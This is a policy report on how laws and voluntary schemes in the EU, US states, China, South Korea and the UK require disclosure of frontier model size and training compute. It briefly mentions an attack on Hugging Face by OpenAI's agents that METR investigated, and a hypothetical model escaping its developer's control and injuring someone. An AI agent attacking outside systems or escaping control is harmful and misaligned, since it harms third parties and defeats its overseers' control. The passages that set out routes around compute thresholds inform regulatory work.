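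The penalties for wrong or missing statements are small, at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. For missing transparency reports, unreported incidents and failures to follow frameworks, both states can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

| Law | In force from | Recipients | Parameter count or compute figure required | Power to ask for one |
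|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Neither | Apparently not |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Neither | Yes, through the disclosure form or new rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | The public; the emergency management agency; the attorney general; auditors | Neither | Yes, through the disclosure form |

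California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, also requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used. The summary should include the number of data points, which can be given as a broad range. A precise token count would supply one of the two inputs to the 6ND rule, but a tenfold range leaves the compute uncertain by the same factor.

### What auditors will be able to see

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

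Auditors must get access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of all documents the developer publishes under the act. They have good reason to ask about compute, because the duty to publish a transparency report depends on whether a model passed 10²⁶ operations, and an auditor checking for missing reports needs to know which models did. The total parameter count is less clearly necessary, since even an auditor checking a 6ND estimate would need only the active parameter count.

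The state sees less than the auditor. A developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the same redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. If either office asks to see the auditor's report, the developer can redact that version too. The report must describe the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so the public might learn that the auditor had seen compute records but not what was in them.

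California passed two laws on AI auditing in 2026, and Governor Newsom signed both on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026; CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 is about independent verification organizations, which assess whether AI systems comply with state law. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first of them, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news report on the website of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

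Both laws mainly address who is qualified to assess a model. McNerney's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, presents SB 813 as a framework for assessments, which does not by itself give assessors a right to enter a company and inspect its records. Neither law seems to require a parameter count or a compute figure, and assessors' access probably still depends on the developer's consent or on a law like the one in Illinois. An auditor who learned a model's size might not be free to share it. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarizes the March 2026 version of that bill, which banned auditors from disclosing information without authorization.

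Access can also be expensive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the news report on McNerney's website, the model use in that investigation cost about $400,000, which OpenAI covered with free credits. METR also used a model from the same family as the one in the attack. An evaluator that cannot pay such costs depends on the company it is evaluating, even if the law guarantees access to documents.

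### Voluntary agreements

#### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The federal government's main contact with developers is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office known as the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes the tests as unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cyberattacks, threats to critical infrastructure, and biological and chemical weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that CAISI was already working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in June 2026.

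These agreements have gone further in practice than the other voluntary arrangements. Under the first two, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, the government could test major new models before and after release. But testing a model's capabilities doesn't require knowing its size. An evaluator who can only send prompts learns little more about the parameter count than a paying customer does, although the evaluator may be able to run recall tests earlier. Nothing in public accounts of the agreements suggests that developers must disclose a parameter count or compute figure, although they may do so informally. Developers can also decline to submit a model, since the agreements are voluntary.

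#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Three of the developers with reported or announced models of around ten trillion parameters signed it, but ByteDance did not.

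Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The information it generates would go first to the auditor and the board, and neither has a duty to pass it on to the government or the public. An auditor of internal controls could well learn the size of a training run, for instance when checking who approved it. It is unclear how far the companies had put the accord into practice by December.

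#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to have outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI. These evaluators could learn about a very large model during training, months before a system card or transparency report was due.

An evaluator who could see the size of the stored weights and knew their precision could calculate the parameter count, and one with the training logs could find the compute used. Evaluators' access to this information will depend on the terms they negotiate with each company, which will probably include confidentiality. A company can also withdraw from a public pledge more easily than from a legal duty. It's unclear whether either company had evaluators in place by December, and the pledges don't cover xAI or ByteDance.

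### Federal bills and the attempt to override the states

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by the beginning of December 2026, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. State AI laws therefore still stand, although the Trump administration has spent a year trying to override them. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute.

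The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. It uses the same threshold as the states, 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Developers above that threshold would have to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and undergo review by independent verification organizations, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

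The bill grew out of a longer draft from June that would have given auditors more access than Illinois does. Licensed auditors would have visited the large developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Labs that failed to comply would have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have established CAISI in law, with $300 million over three years. Auditors with that much access would almost certainly have learned the size of a company's largest models, but the reporting rules would have determined what the government or the public learned.

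As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A New York rule requiring parameter counts would probably be such an obligation. Trahan's office has also said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

That changed after the midterm elections on 3 November, in which the Democrats won both chambers. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would leave in force any state law that protects the public better than the federal one. If that version passed, New York and Illinois could probably still add a model's size to their forms, though someone would have to decide whether doing so made their laws more protective.

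According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the revision would also set disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, where AI does most of the work of developing its own successors. Those requirements could apply to a very large model that a company uses only for its own research. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan hadn't released the full text. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

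## Reporting in China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and international schemes

China's rules on generative AI apply when a company offers a service to the public, so a training run alone doesn't trigger them. ByteDance, whose run of up to ten trillion parameters is among the largest reported, could finish pre-training without filing anything under these rules. South Korea uses training compute as a trigger, as the EU and the American states do. The British arrangement and the two main international schemes are voluntary.

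### China: which models the rules cover

China's main rules are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 2 limits them to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A model that ByteDance used only for its own research, or sold only abroad, would be outside the rules whatever its size.

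Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this covers all typical chatbots and image generators, including those offered through an API, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who interviewed Chinese lawyers about the process in the spring of 2024.

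In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which only around 45% had completed a filing. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305, and Bit Wise notes that these institutions may never have intended to put their models online.

### The two Chinese filing systems

Chinese lawyers speak of a "dual registration system". Regulators introduced the older part in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms. A provider registers its algorithm within ten working days of launching the service, and Bit Wise calls this step largely a formality. *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)*, from CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, lists what the provider files, including the algorithm's name and field of application, a self-assessment report, and details of its data, model, strategy and risk controls. The model details could well include size,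 but CAICT doesn't mention it as a required item.

The newer part is only for generative AI and comes before launch. Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, explains the steps:

1. The company gets a filing form from the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator.
2. It returns the form with a security assessment report, its service agreement and privacy policy, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also provides test accounts, some with its additional content filters and some without.
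3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes it and submits it again.
4. The national office carries out its own review and issues a filing number.

Scholars disagree about whether this is a registration or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say many companies now merely register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan thinks regulators turned registration into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's interviews mostly support Sheehan, because they show the regulator gets access before launch and can keep a service offline. An agency with that power can probably obtain a parameter count by asking, even if no rule requires companies to report it. But under the rules, the agency learns of a model only when the company is ready to launch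 it.

### What the security assessment asks

The assessment is mainly about content. National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) has four chapters of requirements, and the provider must record each provision as met, not met or not applicable. No provision requires the provider to report a parameter count or training compute.

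They are very specific on other matters. Providers must reject a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or "unhealthy". They should have at least 10,000 blocked keywords and at least 2,000 questions to test the model's output for 31 listed risks. Another 500 questions test whether the model refuses what it should, and 500 more test whether it answers harmless questions about subjects such as Chinese history and culture.

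The document addresses compute only indirectly, by requiring providers to assess their supply chain for chips, software and computing power. The assessment is about whether supplies will continue, so a provider could meet the requirement without saying how many chips it used or for how long. The committee also tells providers to watch for long-term risks, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, but doesn't tie this to model size.

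A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), has covered the same subjects since 1 November 2025. It sets requirements for training data, models and safety measures. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, writes in the introduction to its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, that the final version gives much more detail on good practice than an earlier draft, for example on keeping personal data out of training. CSET questions how enforceable the stricter parts are while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

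#### Inspections and the filing form

Officials can find out more once a service is running. Under Article 19 of the Chinese central government's measures, providers must cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. The English translation lists the "sources, models, types" of the data, but "models" here translates 规模, which means scale, so inspectors can ask how much data the developer used. Providers must also give "necessary technical, data, and other supports", which seems broad enough to include the number of active parameters and so allow a 6ND estimate of training compute. Inspectors must keep commercial secrets confidential.

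The filing form may ask for some of this before launch. Guangzhou's guide lists training data and how the algorithm works as topics, but doesn't give the individual questions. Peking University's internal form, *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), may indicate what Chinese institutions consider worth recording. It asks for the number and maker of the training chips, and for the number of tokens of Chinese text, English text and code. It doesn't ask for the number of parameters or the training time, so the answers aren't enough to estimate training compute. It also covers projects still in development, an earlier stage than the national rules ask about.

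### What China publishes

The public learns very little from the filings. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing by 31 October 2026. Local offices had registered another 955 applications that use a filed model through an API or similar means. These applications must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, so users can learn which model they are using but not how large it is.

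Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* collected everything that the CAC had published about each entry in both systems up to April 2025. The records contain:

- the registration number and approval date
- the name of the tool, its owner and the province
- in some cases, a very brief description
- whether the tool is for businesses or consumers, and the app or website in which consumers can use it

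ByteDance had 20 records at the time, Alibaba and its affiliate Ant had 66, and Moonshot AI had 3. Trivium China explains that a higher number just means more subsidiaries, apps or projects. Moonshot later released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model of its time, so the number of records does not indicate model size either.

The lists also make it hard to tell when a company has put a larger model behind an existing service. In September and October 2026 the CAC added 133 services and recorded a change to just one existing filing. Chinese developers surely upgraded more than one filed service in those two months, so either they file major upgrades as new services or most upgrades don't change the published entry.

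Alibaba's *千问算法及模型备案信息说明*, a public notice about its Qwen app, illustrates the problem. It names the algorithm, explains its basic principle and describes in six steps how a request passes through safety filters and the model. It mentions large-scale pre-training but gives no model size. The algorithm's name, which refers to Alibaba's Damo Academy, already appears in CAICT's paper from November 2023. Alibaba's largest published model has since reached 2.4 trillion parameters.

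Companies that want to sell shares may have to disclose more. The Shanghai Stock Exchange has a guideline for large-model developers that don't yet have much revenue and want to list on its technology market. Applicants must show that they have a technical lead, and their public documents should address "model scale and complexity", among other things. The guideline doesn't strictly require a parameter count, but a company with a very large model would have strong reason to include one. ByteDance has far too much revenue to need this route.

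### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that an AI system counts as "high-performance" if its cumulative training compute was at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The American states use essentially the same threshold. The Asia Business Daily traces the figure to a US national security memorandum.

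Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that combines the compute threshold with further, risk-based criteria for frontier systems. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP might therefore be able to argue that the model isn't covered because it doesn't meet the other criteria. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry said in December 2025 it would finalize the decree largely as drafted.

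In September 2025 the Asia Business Daily reported that no model in the world yet met the standard, although the government expected some to meet it soon. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI had released that July. Perhaps Korean officials were unaware of the estimate, or didn't accept it because it came from outside. The ministry will have trouble identifying which models are covered unless the developers tell it.

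#### Duties and reach

Article 32 of the Act sets out the safety duties for high-performance systems, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, have a process for managing incidents, and submit the results. Separate duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which means systems used in ten listed sectors. A system that falls into both categories is subject to both sets of duties.

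None of the legal summaries mentions a duty to report the number of parameters. A report under Article 32 would probably have to cover training compute, since that helps determine whether the duties apply. But a developer might only have to confirm that it had passed the threshold. In that case, the report would not distinguish a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP from one trained with ten times as much.

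The Act also covers conduct abroad if it affects the Korean market. xAI, Anthropic or ByteDance could have duties in South Korea if they offered a sufficiently large model there. A model still in training in Memphis or Beijing hardly affects that market, so the ministry would most likely learn about it around the time of its Korean launch. The International Trade Administration advises American companies to assess their compliance before launching a product. A Korean developer may have to start its risk management earlier, because the duties cover the whole life cycle, but it isn't clear that the developer would have to submit anything during training.

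#### The grace period

Enforcement is light for now. The government planned a grace period of at least a year, during which it would neither investigate companies nor impose administrative sanctions, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The government may extend the period. But according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*, the government has postponed only the fines, until 22 January 2027, and the ministry can still inspect companies, demand data and order them to correct violations.

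Both accounts can be true if the ministry has these powers but has promised not to use them for now. Yoo's report fits this reading, since the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to enforce them flexibly and to suspend fines temporarily.

Even after that, the maximum fine will be 30 million won, about $20,300, and the government would impose it only on companies that ignore an order to correct a violation, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. The EU's maximum is far higher. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would have little financial reason to fear South Korea's fine, although it might still care about its reputation or access to the market.

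### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government's AI Security Institute, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, tests some of the most advanced models before release. It needs the developers' consent, because no British law requires them to submit a model or report its size. Its agreement with each developer determines what it receives. Like CAISI's tests in the United States, its tests mostly measure capabilities and don't require a parameter count.

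Little of this appeared in the institute's early publications. Its first results, from May 2024, identified the five models it had tested only by colours. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They named both models and published detailed results on biology, cyberattacks and software development, but gave neither a parameter count nor a figure for training compute. They had access to both models for a limited time shortly before release, long after pre-training had finished.

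An institute that works closely with a developer may hear about larger models earlier, but it can't require developers to tell it about them. ByteDance or xAI could train a model of any size without informing the institute.

### The Hiroshima and Seoul schemes

The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, as part of the Hiroshima Process. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has run a voluntary reporting framework for the code. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they assess risks, protect their systems, inform the public and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers.

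The questions cover a company's general practices, so it can answer them without disclosing any model's size or training compute. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the first to submit reports, which the OECD published in April 2025, and all three still withhold the sizes of their flagship models. The reports also aren't tied to particular models, so starting a very large training run doesn't call for a new report.

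The Frontier AI Safety Commitments go slightly further on timing. Sixteen companies made them at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, but not ByteDance. The companies promised to define risks they would consider intolerable, publish a safety framework, and assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate, before and during training".

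The companies also promised to be open about how they carry this out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Details they can't publish should still go to trusted parties, including their home governments, again "as appropriate". A company that took this seriously might well tell its government about a ten-trillion-parameter model during training. But the commitments set no deadline and don't specify what information to share, and no authority enforces them. The British lawmakers who objected to Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 accused the company of breaking these commitments but could do little more than complain.

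### During training or only at release

| Scheme | Legally binding | When officials would learn of a large run | Size or compute required |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI filing | Yes | Before the public launch in mainland China | Neither in the security assessment; inspectors can ask about the amount of training data |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Yes, with fines suspended until at least January 2027 | Probably around the launch in South Korea | Compute helps determine who is covered; no known duty to report parameters |
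| UK AI Security Institute | No | Usually shortly before release, if the developer agrees | Neither |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | No | At no set time | Neither |
| Seoul commitments | No | Possibly during training, if the developer decides to tell its government | Neither |

None of these schemes clearly requires a developer to report a training run while it is under way, although Article 52 of the EU's AI Act appears to. ByteDance made no commitment in Seoul, so the first official notice of its model would most likely be an application to the CAC shortly before a Chinese launch. If the CAC accepted the application, the public would see a new name and filing number on the list.

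## Would a ten-trillion-parameter run cross the thresholds, and who would be told

A ten-trillion-parameter model would almost certainly pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if its developer built it like the largest models with published sizes. Whether it would also pass 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American states and South Korea, depends mostly on how much text the developer trained it on.

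### Five runs of the same size

All five models in this table have ten trillion parameters in total. The compute figures come from the 6ND rule.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion (1 in 200) | 30 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 300 billion (1 in 33) | 30 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion (1 in 10) | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
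| 1 trillion (1 in 10) | 50 trillion | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 10 trillion (dense) | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | Yes | Yes |

The last run takes more than 1,300 times as much compute as the first. The second run is the most realistic. If a model has 290 to 400 billion active parameters, in proportion with the largest disclosed models, its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP after 4 to 6 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ after about 42 to 57 trillion. Microsoft probably trained MAI-Base-2 on about 50 trillion tokens, and pre-training on a similar number could end on either side of the higher threshold. Post-training could also take the second run past 10²⁶ if it used 85% as much compute as pre-training.

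The first run is far sparser than any of those models, though large lookup tables like DeepSeek's might make such a design workable. Its training compute is only 10% below the EU's threshold. If the developer added mid-training in the same proportion as Microsoft did for MAI-Thinking-1, the total would be just over 10²⁵.

The third and fourth runs use a larger share of their parameters than the disclosed models do. They can't be ruled out for xAI, since the published figures for Grok 4 would make more sense if it used an unusually large share. The dense run follows the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, but it would occupy all of Colossus 2, as it was in August 2026, for about ten months.

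Alibaba's next models could well fall between the two thresholds. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2026 that the company would train a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Jakarta Post's *Alibaba plans AI model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters* (2026). Alibaba expects its Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 series to reach that size, and Qwen 4 was already in training then. If the models activate the same share of their parameters as Qwen3.8 and train on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3-Max did, pre-training them would take between 4.3 × 10²⁵ and 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

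Larger runs would clear both thresholds more easily. Live Science's *Huawei unveils 'SuperCluster' architecture designed to make 1 million AI chips work* reports that Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm, expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to aim for models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years. Huawei wants to sell these laboratories the hardware, so he has an interest in making that forecast. A 40-trillion-parameter model with 1 in 28 parameters active would take about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train on 30 trillion tokens.

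### Which compute counts

The counting rules matter when a run ends close to a threshold. The EU's rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. California's *SB 53* has only one sentence on counting, so it doesn't settle most of the cases in this table.

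| Compute | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Training of an earlier model whose weights the new one starts from | Counts | Counts, at least if the same developer trained both |
| Generating unpublished synthetic data | Counts, including data the developer throws away | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
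| Training the teacher model in distillation | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |

Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. If it merges several models, as Microsoft did with its three specialists, the compute used to train each one counts.

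The exclusions can decide whether a model crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Microsoft's two test runs for comparing data mixtures took about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MAI-Thinking-1 itself took about 7.0 × 10²⁴ before post-training. Together they exceed the threshold, but the guidelines leave out the test runs because only the researchers, not the model, learned from them.

A failed pre-training run is harder to classify. In the EU, the lost compute probably doesn't count if the developer abandons the run and starts again from random parameters. If the developer goes back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, the compute up to that point counts because the final model inherits the checkpoint's weights. The developer could reasonably leave out the compute spent after the checkpoint, since researchers at most learned something from it. In California, that later compute could be part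 of "the original training run", a phrase the act doesn't define.

The European Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 9 × 10²⁴ operations when the true figure is nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵. Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so training in an 8-bit format doesn't lower the total.

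Developers of large mixtures of experts would overestimate their compute if they used the annex's version of the 6ND rule, which counts all parameters and which the Commission offers only for some dense models. For the second run above, it would give 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 33 times the correct figure. The annex also has a more general formula that avoids this problem by multiplying the number of passes through the model by the operations per pass.

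The Commission's footnote on long contexts looks like a mistake. It lets developers ignore attention if the parameter count is well above a twelfth of the context length, which is true of almost every language model. Kaplan and colleagues, the Commission's source for the formula, compared the model's *width* with a twelfth of the context length. A model with a width of 8,192 would fail their test at the 262,144 tokens that Microsoft used in its last mid-training phase.

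### Models in training and in internal use

The guidelines are clearer than the Act about models that don't exist yet. The Commission wants developers to estimate the compute before the large pre-training run begins, and the two-week deadline for the notice runs from that estimate. If the estimate is below the threshold, developers should keep tracking their compute use throughout development.

The notice should include the estimate, to two significant figures, and how the developer arrived at it. A developer that argues its model poses no systemic risk is "strongly advised" to add other facts, including the number of parameters. Only at this point might the Commission receive the parameter count before release without asking for it.

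If a developer does not notify the Commission and the Commission later designates the model, the duties apply from when the model met the condition, not from the date of the designation. A company that plans to keep its model out of Europe has some support in the guidelines for not sending a notice, because their passage on runs already planned or under way in August 2025 refers to developers that intend to place the model on the EU market.

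California's SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. Because that definition is in the past tense, a frontier developer could be working on a model that isn't yet a frontier model, and the rules on incidents apply only to frontier models. If the model escaped its developer's control at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and injured someone, the developer could argue that it didn't have to report it.

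Letting outsiders test a finished model doesn't trigger SB 53's transparency report, because giving third parties access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. But a large developer has to review its risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company.

The EU's rules on internal use could reach further. A ten-trillion-parameter model that filters every answer from a chatbot sold in Europe would probably count as essential to providing a service, and therefore as placed on the market. A model that only helps researchers plan experiments probably wouldn't, although it might still be covered because of its systemic risk.

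### Models made from other models

Suppose a developer uses a ten-trillion-parameter model with 300 billion active parameters to write 10 trillion tokens of private training data for a small model with 35 billion active parameters. Generating the data takes 2 operations per active parameter per token, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the small model takes another 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total under the EU rules is 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold because the larger model's training doesn't count. If the developer had generated 15 trillion tokens and discarded a third of them, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the small model would be covered.

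Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm post, interprets the guidelines differently. It concludes that smaller variants remain general-purpose models if the original met the test, because the original's compute counts too. The guidelines partly support this. The Commission treats everything a developer builds downstream of its large pre-training run as the same model, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. But the annex explicitly excludes the compute used to train a distillation parent. The law firm's reading therefore works well for a compressed copy of the same weights, but is much weaker for a new small model that has learned only from the large one's answers.

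New York's original RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act dropped that clause, along with a requirement that the frontier model's compute cost more than $100 million. A developer can now distill much of a frontier model's ability into a small model that falls under none of the three state laws, provided the small model's own training stays below 10²⁶ operations.

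Growing a large model from a smaller one is a less useful way around the rules, because both the EU and California count the training compute of the two models together. Suppose a developer trains a model with 80 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, using 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then copies and adds experts until the model has ten trillion parameters, 300 billion of them active, and trains it on another 45 trillion tokens, using 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second phase alone stays below 10²⁶ FLOP, but the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶.

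This gets more complicated when the smaller model is someone else's open-weight model. In the EU, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for the result if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original poses systemic risk and the company can't determine or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a model with systemic risk has to notify the Commission, because the modified model also counts as posing systemic risk. SB 53's threshold depends on how much computing power the *developer* has used or intends to use. A company that spent 8.1 × 10²⁵ operations on weights it had downloaded could argue that the 2.4 × 10²⁵ used to train the original weren't its own.

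### Runs split between companies or countries

The EU counts all the compute used to train a model, even if the run is split between data centres in several countries, and the developer's duties depend on where it sells the model. If one company has another train a model on its behalf and then sells it under its own name, the seller is responsible. For a consortium, the European Commission usually holds the coordinator responsible, or otherwise the consortium itself, and decides case by case.

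A developer outside the EU can also sell its model to another company on the clear condition that nobody use it in the EU. If the buyer builds the model into a product and sells that product there anyway, the buyer takes over the developer's duties. It would then have to document the compute and parameter count of a model it did not train, and it might not know either figure.

The American laws are weaker on joint runs. SB 53 adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates but has no similar rule for compute. If two unrelated companies each contributed 6 × 10²⁵ operations to one model, each could claim to be below the threshold. A court might well reject that argument, since the model is clearly above it. Moving the run abroad is a less effective way to avoid the law, at least in New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the law as covering models "developed,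 deployed, or operating" in the state.

### One run from start to release

A hypothetical Californian company has more than $500 million in revenue, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and plans to sell its next model in Europe. The model has ten trillion parameters, of which 300 billion are active. Pre-training covers 50 trillion tokens and takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company expects post-training to add 3 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶.

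The company starts training on 4 January 2027 with 12,288 GB300 chips, the number Nvidia used to demonstrate its training software, and matches the speed of that demonstration. The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP on the ninth day. Pre-training ends after 80 days, on 25 March, with total compute still below 10²⁶ FLOP. The run passes that threshold in April, a third of the way through post-training. Staff begin using the model in May, and the company releases it in September.

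| Stage | European Commission | California, New York and Illinois | Other governments | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Notice with the estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the method behind it | At most the company's details, in New York and Illinois; no figures | Nothing | At most the company's name on a state list |
| Past 10²⁵ FLOP, January | Nothing new | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the Commission lists the model |
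| Past 10²⁶ FLOP, April | Nothing new | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Internal use, from May | The technical file on request, if this use counts as placing on the market | Risk summaries, normally every three months; no size or compute required | Nothing | Nothing |
| Tests before release | Nothing new | Nothing new | Access for CAISI and the UK institute, if the company agrees; no size or compute required | Nothing, unless someone publishes results |
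| Release, September | On request: total parameters, compute, amount of data and chip-days | The public transparency report | South Korea, if the company launches there: risk results, and probably that compute exceeds 10²⁶ | Transparency report and a summary of the training content; no size or compute required |

The Commission is the only authority that learns about the run before it starts, and the figure it receives is fairly precise. With a 30% margin, however, 1.2 × 10²⁶ could mean anything from 8.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶, so even the Commission couldn't be sure that the model exceeded the American threshold.

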